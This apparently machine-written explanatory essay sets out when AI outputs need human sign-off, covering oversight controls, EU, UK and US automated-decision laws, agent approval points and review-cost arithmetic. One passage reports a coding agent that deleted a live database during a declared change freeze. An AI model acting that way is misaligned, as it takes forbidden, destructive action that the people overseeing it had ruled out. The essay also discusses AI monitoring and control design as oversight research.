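# Which AI outputs need human sign-off: decisions about people, published content, customer reliance, financial transactions and safety

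## What human sign-off is, and how it differs from monitoring, sampling and appeal

Human sign-off means that a named person, who has the power to refuse, approves a specific output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes effect. For example, an insurance claims handler signs off on a refusal letter drafted by an AI system by reading it and deciding whether to send it. The practice is far older than AI. Accountants countersign payments, and editors approve pages before they are printed. But an AI system can write more letters in an hour than an office can read in a week, so someone has to choose which ones need a person's approval. Organisations and lawmakers often choose by category, and five categories recur: decisions about people, published content, outputs that customers rely on, financial transactions and outputs that affect safety.

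An output is anything the system produces that someone or something else uses. It may be a score, such as a 0.83 probability that a claim is fraudulent, a text such as a letter, an answer to a question, or an action such as a bank transfer. Outputs take effect at different times. A letter takes effect when it is sent, and a transfer when the system makes it. An answer in a chat window takes effect as soon as the customer reads it, so the customer has to wait if someone must approve it first. A score has no effect until a person or a rule acts on it.

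An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines agents more narrowly, as components that run on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), reason autonomously and call tools, which are functions for fetching data or taking actions. One task can involve dozens of outputs. For example, an agent that handles a burst pipe may open the insurance policy, look up the weather, write to a plumber and pay the bill. The paper also describes "human-in-the-loop" checkpoints, where a running agent pauses to get permission, clarification or other input from a person. Only the pause for permission can be sign-off, because a person who answers a question, such as which of two addresses is right, supplies a fact without approving anything.

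### Four conditions

An approval counts as sign-off when it meets four conditions:

1. It comes before the output takes effect.
2. It concerns that output, and not only the system, template or rule behind it.
3. The person can refuse, and a refusal stops the output.
4. It leaves a record of who approved.

Many common arrangements fail one of these conditions. A manager who reads yesterday's refusals is too late to stop them. A compliance officer who approved a letter template has not approved the individual letters made from it. A clerk whose screen offers only a "continue" button cannot refuse. If a team shares one login, nobody can later tell who approved an output, even if someone read every line.

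Bulk approval is harder to classify. Suppose a manager releases 200 payouts with one click. If she can open each payout and remove it from the list, she has signed off on all 200, though perhaps without reviewing them well. If the screen shows only the total, she has approved the total but not the individual payouts.

The four conditions don't cover how well the person reviews the output, so someone who approves it without reading it has still signed off. The legal standard of meaningful human review requires more than that. How often signers catch errors is an empirical question.

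### One insurer's day

On the morning after a storm, a home insurer's AI systems might refuse a claim for water damage, draft a press release about the company's response, tell a customer by chat whether the policy covers frozen pipes, pay £1,800 into a policyholder's account and send a contractor instructions for repairing a flooded gas boiler. A person could sign off each of these. The company could also involve a person in four other ways.

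| Control | When the person acts | What the person examines | What happens to a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Before the output takes effect | That output | The person can stop it |
| System approval | Before the system runs, or when it changes | A model, template, rule or limit | It goes out, unless the rule or limit blocks it |
| Monitoring | While the system runs | Alerts, totals, a live feed | It has often taken effect already; the person can stop the system before more follow |
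| Sampling | After outputs have taken effect | A share of them | It stands, unless it falls in the sample |
| Appeal | After the output has taken effect, when someone affected asks | The disputed output | It stands, unless someone affected objects |

Sign-off and system approval are often used in the same process. For example, a finance director might approve a limit of £2,000, so that the system makes smaller payments by itself and a named person approves each larger one. The £1,800 payment would then have gone out under system approval, because a person approved the limit but nobody approved the payment itself.

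Monitoring tracks patterns across many outputs. If the system normally refuses 8 claims in 100 and this morning refuses 30, a supervisor who watches the refusal rate can halt the system. A single wrong refusal on an ordinary morning barely moves the rate, so the supervisor has no reason to look at that claim.

Sampling is mostly a way to measure how often a system is wrong. Suppose the chat system gives 5,000 answers a day, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer reads 2% of all answers the next day. She reads 100 answers and finds, on average, two of the wrong ones. The company gets a rough estimate of its error rate, but the other 98 customers who got wrong answers get no help. Signing off all 5,000 answers at a minute each would take about 83 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven people, and every customer would have to wait. The press release is a single text, so signing it off takes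 only ten minutes.

Appeal works only if someone notices the error and wants it corrected. The policyholder whose claim was refused may well appeal, but one who receives £1,800 instead of £800 probably won't. The press release affects no specific person who could appeal, and an appeal against the boiler instructions may come too late to prevent a gas leak.

### Levels of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They separated four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out.

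They set out ten levels of automation for selecting a decision. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

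Sign-off is level 5, at which an output is held until someone approves it. At level 6, an output goes out unless someone objects, even if nobody has read it. If the insurer's refusal letters leave automatically after four hours unless a handler objects, the handler has a veto, and on a busy day most letters will leave without anyone's approval.

Separating these functions also shows where sign-off belongs when a system produces a score. A fraud score automates analysis. If a handler weighs the score with the rest of the file and then refuses the claim, the refusal is the decision that needs sign-off, and nobody needs to approve the score. If a rule refuses every claim that scores above 0.8, the score is in practice the decision, and a person must sign off after the score is produced and before the refusal letter is sent. In both cases, a handler who used to judge claims now judges a machine's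 assessments of them, which illustrates the point Parasuraman and colleagues stressed, that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

### Five categories of different kinds

The five categories are based on different criteria, so one output can belong to several of them. "Decisions about people" and "customer reliance" are defined by who is affected, either the person the output concerns or the customer who acts on it. "Published content" is defined by a channel, "financial transactions" by an act, and "safety" by a hazard.

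The categories overlap. The insurer's refusal is a decision about a person and also determines whether the insurer pays. The boiler instructions affect safety, and if a customer receives them through the chat window, the customer relies on them too. A press release that promises payment within ten days is published content that policyholders will rely on when making plans. Narrower definitions would not remove the overlap, because a single event can have an addressee, a channel and a hazard at once. It therefore works better to check every output against all five categories than to assign it to just one.

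### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Readers often take Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal text on human oversight of AI, for a sign-off rule. It applies only to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is stand-alone systems that are high-risk because of their use. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lists these uses as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. Cooley, another law firm, counts insurance among the high-risk uses, but the Act's own entry covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so the home insurer's refusal letter falls outside it.

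Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision with the amendments of July 2026, the provider's main duty is to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor its operation, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against other evidence) and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any situation, and to stop the system.

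None of this obliges anyone to approve each output. A hospital or an employer could meet these requirements with a trained supervisor who watches thousands of outputs, can reverse any of them, and has a working stop button, which is monitoring in the terms used above. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring only that a person be able to override, not that a person be present. That seems slightly too strong, because overseers must be able to "duly monitor" the system's operation, which requires someone to watch it. But Bauer is right that the standard concerns a capability. He adds that regulators will struggle to verify it, because they can see that a company assigned and trained someone but cannot easily see whether that person could really overturn a result. According to Bauer, under the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, a company does not take a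 system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn its output.

Article 14 does contain one sign-off rule, which supports this reading because it shows that the drafters wrote approval of each result into the Act where they intended it. The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

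As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to systems inside products from 2 August 2028, a year late. According to the regulation's recitals, the rules were postponed because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities and procedures for checking it.

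Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Even so, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An organisation that wants a person to approve certain outputs in 2027 will mostly have to base that decision on other laws or its own judgment of the risk.

### Approval points for agents

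Sign-off is hardest to apply to agents, because they act in long chains. In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers, AI companies and government institutes to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome as the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Its tenth principle, on human oversight, starts with the concession that as chains of action grow longer, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action".

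They propose that people make decisions at defined points, which an organisation sets according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Between those points, the organisation uses other methods, including monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems. To guide where the points go, they cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. IMDA also tells organisations to audit regularly whether the human oversight still works.

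Bengio and colleagues do not measure whether human approval is "impossible", and they describe the companion report's findings as exploratory. People plainly cannot approve every step an agent takes, including each file it opens. It is much less obvious that they cannot approve every payment above £2,000 or every letter that refuses a claim. How many approvals an organisation needs depends on which actions it counts as needing one, and most of an agent's steps change nothing outside the system.

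Commercial products already combine these controls. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The software framework LangChain lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call that a policy marks for review. Bengio and colleagues find that such designs share a pattern in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents the relevant information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. This pattern meets all four conditions for sign-off, at a few points in the chain.

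Everywhere else the organisation depends on being able to stop the agent and undo what it did. Bengio and colleagues set out a separate principle that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, through controls the agent cannot tamper with. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them as one unit. A company can correct a database entry but cannot retract an email that a customer has read, so irreversibility is one of the triggers for approval.

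The companion report also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This replaces sign-off with system approval, one kind of action at a time. It is sensible for frequent actions with a track record, such as small payouts. For rare and irreversible actions, there will be few past cases to judge by, and ten thousand correct payments of £200 are weak evidence that the agent will get its first payment of £200,000 right.

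## What makes an output consequential

An output is consequential when an error in it would do enough harm, and be hard enough to undo, to justify requiring sign-off. Its category alone isn't enough to decide this, because a $3 refund and a $3 million transfer are both financial transactions, and even a bakery's opening hours are published content. Seven tests are more useful. A difference on any one of them can decide whether an output needs a person's approval, even when two outputs are otherwise much alike.

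### Seven tests

Severity is the most obvious test. Suppose an AI system sends one customer an email that misspells her name, and another an email that contains a stranger's medical diagnosis. The sender can't unsend either email, each reaches one person, and each reader spots the mistake at once, so the two mistakes differ only in how much harm they do.

Whether an output can be undone is a separate factor in how consequential it is. In 2025 a coding agent being tried out deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, and the data was recovered only because the platform had kept a snapshot. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, concludes that reversibility was the boundary that mattered, not the instruction the agent had received.

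People often merge these two tests into one score. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, a Japanese news report, describes a scale that the AI company Anthropic uses to grade harm done by its coding agent. Local changes that the user can undo score 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible damage, such as a leak of a company's entire source code, scores 10. The scale helps rank incidents, but it can't show whether a backup would have made approval unnecessary.

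The number of people reached matters even when each of them loses little. A wrong helpline number wastes five minutes when a chatbot gives it to one customer, but more than 3,000 hours when it goes out in a text message to 40,000 customers.

How consequential an output is also depends on whether anyone downstream would notice an error. If an AI payroll system underpays employees by $15, the employer will hear about it on payday. If it pays $15 a month too little into their pensions, perhaps nobody will notice for thirty years. The employer could correct either error easily, but only once someone has found it.

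Some serious outputs are too urgent to wait for sign-off. Disconnecting a company's payment server stops all sales, so the company would normally want a manager to approve it. But if an attacker is copying customer records from that server, waiting ten minutes for the manager may do more harm than losing the sales. Ghanem's solution is a form of system approval called an "action envelope", a class of actions, with limits, that an accountable person authorises in advance. The system takes actions inside the envelope at once, provided the organisation can undo them soon enough, and people audit them afterwards. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and if they cannot wait, the system may not take them at all.

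Some AI outputs can be checked reliably without a person. For example, an ordinary program can redo the sum when an AI system adds up a $50,000 invoice. But if the system values a painting at $50,000, the only check is another opinion.

The last test is whether the people who bear the loss agreed to the risk. Suppose a woman lets an AI agent book her flights without checking with her, and a wrong booking costs her $400. Her employer's scheduling system also wrongly drops her from two shifts, which costs her another $400. She chose the first risk and could have required the agent to get her approval, but nobody asked her about the second.

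### The cost rule

Six of the seven tests feed into a single comparison. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss if it is, and r the share of that loss that someone can recover later. Without review, the expected loss per output is p × (1 − r) × L. A reviewer with catch rate d, the share of wrong outputs she stops, reduces it to p × (1 − d) × (1 − r) × L. The difference between the two is what review saves. Sign-off pays when the saving exceeds c, the cost of review:

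p × d × (1 − r) × L > c

Suppose an AI system drafts quotes for a building firm. It gets 2% of them wrong, and each wrong quote costs $5,000, though the firm can usually recover half by renegotiating. Review costs $8 per quote, of which only $5 is for the reviewer's time. Delay costs another $1, and the remaining $2 is the average loss from wrongly rejecting good quotes, which happens one time in a hundred and costs $200 each time.

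The expected loss without review is 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50 per quote. If a review costs $8, the reviewer must catch 16% of errors (8 ÷ 50) to break even. A reviewer who catches 60% saves $30 per quote, more than the review costs. One who catches 13.6%, the share of testers who stopped a dangerous command in an Anthropic experiment, saves $6.80, so the review loses money.

The quotes were the same in both cases, so an output can fail the rule because the reviewer is poor, even when the output could do harm. An output can also pass the rule and still be unsafe to release after sign-off, because the rule only compares sign-off with no sign-off. If a wrong quote cost $5 million, even the 13.6% reviewer would save $6,800 per quote, which is enough to pass, but she would still leave an expected loss of $43,200 on each one.

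Severity and the number of people reached determine L. How often people notice errors and how much of the loss they can then undo determine r. If they notice 40% of errors and can then undo 90% of the loss, r is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Time pressure lowers d and raises c. An independent check lowers p before the output reaches the reviewer.

The rule adds up losses without regard to who bears them, so L has to include everyone's loss. A company that counts only its own losses will get the wrong answer. If the building firm bears $500 of the $5,000 and its customers bear the rest, the better reviewer saves the firm only $3, so the firm skips an $8 review that would have saved $30 in all. The rule also has no term for consent, so it can't settle whether the firm may expose its customers to that loss without asking them.

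The catch rate also depends on whose errors the checker is looking for, which matters most when the checker is another AI model. Ghanem adapts a model from the 1980s by Eckhardt and Lee, who studied why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Each task x has a chance b(x) that the builder gets it wrong and a chance t(x) that the checker misses the error. The share of all outputs that are wrong and slip through is

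E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over tasks, and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the tasks that defeat the builder also tend to defeat the checker. Say a system errs in 2% of its outputs and a checker misses 10% of errors planted by someone else. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of outputs are wrong and slip through. If the checker misses 40% of this particular system's errors, 0.8% do. Models trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, so a score on planted errors can flatter them. Using several models helps somewhat. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131.

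### Choosing which outputs to hold

When the average error rate is 2%, some outputs may still be much more likely to be wrong than others. In a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed what is now called the reject option, which lets a machine decline to classify an item and pass it on. The machine should reject an item when its chance of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For the building firm, a review costs $8 and an unrecovered error costs $2,500, so an output should go to review when its chance of error exceeds 0.32%.

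Chow's rule assumes a fixed cost for each output passed to a person and leaves out the chance that the person also gets it wrong. Including the share of errors the reviewer catches raises the threshold for review. The firm should hold quotes whose chance of error exceeds 0.53% if its reviewer catches 60% of errors, or 2.35% if the reviewer catches 13.6%.

Suppose 90% of the quotes are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 10% are unusual, with an error rate of 15.5%. The average error rate is still 2%. The better reviewer saves $7.50 on each routine quote, just under the cost of reading it, and $232.50 on each unusual one. Even the weaker reviewer saves about $53 on an unusual quote. So the firm should hold the unusual quotes for review and release the rest, whichever reviewer it has. This works only if the system can tell the two kinds apart. A system that assigns high confidence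 to wrong quotes will classify its worst errors as routine, and the firm will release them without review.

Learning to defer, a later machine-learning method, also accounts for what the person is good at. Developers train the system on records of its own errors and the person's, so that it hands over the cases the person is likely to handle better. These are often different from the cases in which the machine is least sure. If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to read, the machine is likely to be wrong, but the person is unlikely to catch the error, so handing it over gains little.

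The method needs past cases with known right answers. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magentic-UI* that these are scarce for agents. A classifier's developers can check afterwards whether deferring would have helped, but nobody has a comparable record of the right moments to interrupt a user in the middle of a task. Mozannar and colleagues used informal testing to decide their own agent's instructions on when to ask for help.

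### Approval rules for agents

Magentic-UI, which Mozannar and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, is a research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files for a user. Whether an action needs the user's approval depends mainly on whether it can be undone. Developers label each type of action in advance. The system asks the user to approve or refuse actions labelled "always irreversible", such as uploading a file, and carries out those labelled "never irreversible", such as scrolling, without asking. If an action is labelled "maybe irreversible", such as clicking a button, which may open a menu or buy a car, a language model decides whether the user must approve it.

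The rule adds little overhead because most actions never reach the user or the model. It is also crude, because it gives the same label to uploading a holiday photograph and uploading a customer database, although the second could do far more damage.

Twelve people tried the system for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval, and four endorsed approval for payments. The cost rule is consistent with both views, since anyone can empty a cart without losing anything, which puts r close to 1. But two participants wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary. A sample of twelve can't show how common that preference is. There is a good case for letting users choose which actions need approval in this setting, because they bear most of the loss.

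Four of the five criteria in Ghanem's rule match tests above: consequence, reversibility, time and verifiability (whether an independent check exists). The fifth is adversarial exposure, or whether an attacker can shape the system's input. It should be a separate criterion because p is no longer stable when someone is trying to cause the error. For example, a claimant who discovers that a certain kind of edited photograph gets a payout will send more of them.

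| Most autonomy allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Easy to undo, low consequence, independently checkable and hard to attack | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| Autonomy within an envelope | Easy to undo or independently checkable, with too little time for review; or only one condition for full autonomy missing | Blocking a source of traffic, with automatic expiry |
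| Approval of each action | High consequence or hard to undo, with time for review | Merging AI-written code that handles logins |
| Advice only | No good independent check, and either high consequence or open to attack | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| Always a person's decision | Changes to requirements, envelopes or models; accepting the remaining risk | Switching off a security control |

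Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". However, the rule can give conflicting answers. For example, an action may have high consequences but be easy to undo, independently checkable and hard to attack, with time for review. It may run within an envelope because it lacks only one condition for full autonomy, but a person should approve it because it has high consequences and there is time for review. An organisation that adopts the rule has to decide which answer to follow. It also has to define "high", since Ghanem leaves the thresholds to the person accountable for the system. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the rule.

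Both rules at least judge actions, whereas *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) rates whole uses of AI by risk and matches each rating to a form of oversight, with monitoring for low-risk uses and a person in the loop for medium- and high-risk ones. It lists financial fraud detection as a use suited to monitoring. But the same fraud system may query a $20 card payment and freeze a family's only bank account on a Friday night, and a single rating doesn't distinguish between those two outputs.

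### Three objections to the cost rule

The first difficulty is that nobody knows p for a new system. An organisation can instead work out the error rate above which sign-off pays, then test whether the system's true rate is below it. For the building firm's better reviewer, that threshold is about one wrong quote in 188. As a statistical rule of thumb, if n outputs contain no errors, the error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so the firm would need about 560 error-free quotes to justify dropping the review. If the people checking those quotes catch only 60% of errors, it would need about 940. A firm that sends 200 quotes a day can reach that number within a week, but a company that makes one acquisition a year never will, and it should keep a person's approval for as long as a wrong decision would be expensive.

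One moral objection to the cost rule is that rights have no price, so there is no L to enter for a wrongful arrest. This is only partly convincing, because an official who spends ten minutes on a file when she could have spent an hour has already limited the effort she will make to avoid an error, even if she never puts a figure on it. But someone may also have a claim to have a human consider her case, even if a machine would err less often. Review would then have a value beyond catching errors, which the rule can't measure. Lawmakers can require sign-off outright in such cases, as the EU AI Act does with its two-person check on remote biometric identification. The cost rule should then govern only the outputs that the law leaves open. The catch rate still matters where the law requires a reviewer, because a reviewer who stops almost no errors gives little protection against a wrongful arrest.

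The objection from repeated faults is correct, as the arithmetic shows. Suppose an AI system fills in 10,000 letters from one template, and there is a 2% chance that the template states the wrong deadline. Each wrong letter would cost $50, half of it recoverable, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors at $8 a check. Checking a single letter has an expected saving of only $0.30, so under the rule nobody should read any of them. Reading them all would cost $80,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000. But one $8 check of the template has an expected saving of $3,000, because a single correction fixes all 10,000 letters.

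Before using the rule, an organisation has to work out how many separate errors it faces, which may be far fewer than the number of outputs. Checking a template won't catch every error, because a system that writes each letter afresh can make a mistake in just one, and some shared faults appear only in certain letters, such as those to customers with two policies. Checking the template and reading one letter of each type would find many of the shared faults. One-off mistakes call for sign-off on individual letters where the loss is large enough, and for sampling and appeal otherwise.

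### Proof in place of reading

A mathematical proof can replace human review for some outputs. In formal verification, someone writes a specification of exactly how a program must behave, and a proof shows that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. A small separate program, the proof checker, tests each step of the proof. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it doesn't matter if the AI system writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

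In mathematics, a person can sometimes rely on a computer to check most of an AI's output. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model, Claude, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times, 2026) explains why a computer can be trusted to check such a proof. The core of Lean's checker is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Nobody has to read all the code, but a person does have to confirm that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis. This is feasible because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis says.

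Software has no such agreed statement. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem released proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a way to avoid the years of expert effort that such proofs used to take. Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which run a program on varied inputs to try to make it crash, into specifications. It then wrote proofs that the programs meet those specifications. A separate checker called Rocq verified the proofs, so developers did not have to check every line by hand, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*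 (2026), and reading them at one line a second without a break would take more than five years.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that the test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, nobody needs to read the code for crashes. But the proofs don't cover whether the output is correct, so an image library could satisfy all of them and still display every photograph upside down.

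Someone has to decide what a software verification tool should prove. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article on companies building such tools, Metz notes that AI can verify an application only after someone has specified how it should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong in use. Ghanem similarly holds that a checker can show that a program meets its specification, but only the people the program serves can decide whether the specification is right.

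The same division of labour works for simpler checks. An insurer can have a program block any payment that exceeds the policy limit or goes to an unregistered account, so nobody needs to look for those errors. But a payment can pass both checks and still go to someone whose roof was leaking before the storm. A person has to notice that the rules don't cover this. Looking for such omissions is worth hours of work because an omission in the rules affects every payment, just as a fault in a template affects every letter.

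She also has to ask what the proof assumes. FlashProve, another Anthropic prototype, produces a proof that a particular AI model generated a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a set of Lean statements and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team won't promise that all three match, so someone has to check the Lean statements by hand. Even a sound proof about a program doesn't cover the software the program runs on. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes fuzz-testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the verified program ran on.

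## Decisions about people

A decision about a person determines what one identifiable person gets, keeps, loses, pays or must do, based on information about that person. Refusing a claim, rejecting a job application and setting one tenant's deposit are examples. Raising every tenant's rent by 3% is not, because the landlord hasn't assessed any of them individually. Many laws cover these decisions, but most give people notice or a right of appeal, and only a few require human sign-off.

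Most of the high-risk areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act concern decisions about people. These decisions include filtering job applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, admitting students, assessing creditworthiness, granting public benefits and examining asylum claims. The Act's duties for these systems do not yet apply, so an organisation has to look first to privacy, consumer and employment law.

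### How much the machine must contribute

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. It forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract with that person, another law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

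The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new articles keep the word "solely" and define it as having no meaningful human involvement. In a larger change, organisations may now make most solely automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, provided they tell the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains these tests in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which it put out for consultation on 31 March. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

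From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply with California privacy regulations that cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to *Reminder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Taft, Stettinius & Hollister, a decision counts as human only if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

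Colorado has the lowest threshold. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers a tool if it "materially influences" a decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

### One ranking under four laws

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job. An AI tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top ten and invites four people to interview. The 390 applicants ranked below the top ten get a rejection email.

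A person considered only the top ten of the 400 applicants. The recruiter's choice to stop at ten set a cut-off, which is system approval, and involved no judgment about the applicant in 11th place. This is true even if, as the employer might argue, the recruiter could have opened any file. The decision about the other 390 was therefore probably "solely" automated under both the EU and the UK rules. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. By the same reasoning, the tool substantially replaced human decision-making under California's test.

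Colorado's law covers all 400, because the ranking determined which applications the recruiter read. *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an article by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, discusses almost the same case, in which a manager mostly interviews the top scorers among several hundred applicants. It concludes that the rankings may have materially influenced the result.

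Now suppose the recruiter reads all 400 applications alongside their scores, understands what the scores mean and is free to choose anyone. The tool then falls outside California's rules, because a person makes each decision, but Colorado's still apply if the ranking affects whom she chooses. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) says there is "no categorical human-review exception", and adds that an employer would have little reason to use a tool whose output made no difference.

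| Law | What brings a tool in | Recruiter reads 10 of 400 | Recruiter properly reviews all 400 | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing | Probably applies to the 390 | Does not apply, unless the score in effect decides | Ban with three exceptions |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | No meaningful human involvement | Probably applies to the 390 | Does not apply | Allowed in most cases, with safeguards |
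| California privacy rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Probably applies to the 390 | Does not apply | Notice, access, and an opt-out or human appeal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Materially influences the decision | Applies to all 400 | Applies if the ranking affected the outcome | Notice, explanation, and human review on request |

Two details could change the California row. The state's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado's have no size limit and include nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California also waives the opt-out for tools that an employer uses only to assess whether applicants can do the job, if the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The ranking tool might qualify, and the 390 would then be entitled to notice and an explanation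 but could not opt out of it.

Reading 400 applications at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. In California, an employer that has someone do this reading is exempt from the notice and access duties. The exemption encourages human review, but it also encourages employers to claim a review that barely took place. Colorado avoids much of this problem because its rules depend on whether the tool made a difference to the decision, though employers there gain less by paying someone to read the files.

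In Colorado, human review can still count as evidence of whether an AI output materially influenced a decision. Rules that the state's Department of Law drafted in October 2026 presumed material influence whenever the decision-maker had looked at an output about the person and the decision agreed with it. An employer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A good reviewer will often agree with a good tool, so the presumption would apply most often to accurate tools.

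The objection is right about the logic, but an employer can prove what happened much more easily than a rejected applicant can. It can have the recruiter record her own assessment before she sees the score. If she sees the score first, even she may not know how much it swayed her. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the rules as adopted in November still treat a decision-maker's review of an output as one way a tool may materially influence a decision. The firm advises employers to keep records showing that they decided independently.

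### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed the gap between "solely" and "materially influence". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold lenders scores estimating how likely people were to repay their debts. After a bank refused her a loan, one applicant asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

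The court was worried that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA could then avoid Article 22 by saying that the bank had decided, and the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling means that Article 22 can apply even when a human takes the last step. If a software vendor ranks the 400 applicants and the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking, the vendor's ranking may count as the decision, even if she opens every file.

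The court did not say how much weight counts as "strongly". A lender that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly qualifies. A lender that gives the score a third of the weight, alongside income and existing debts, is much harder to classify. Colorado's test covers both lenders without requiring anyone to measure the exact weight, but it also imposes duties on many tools that only slightly influence a decision.

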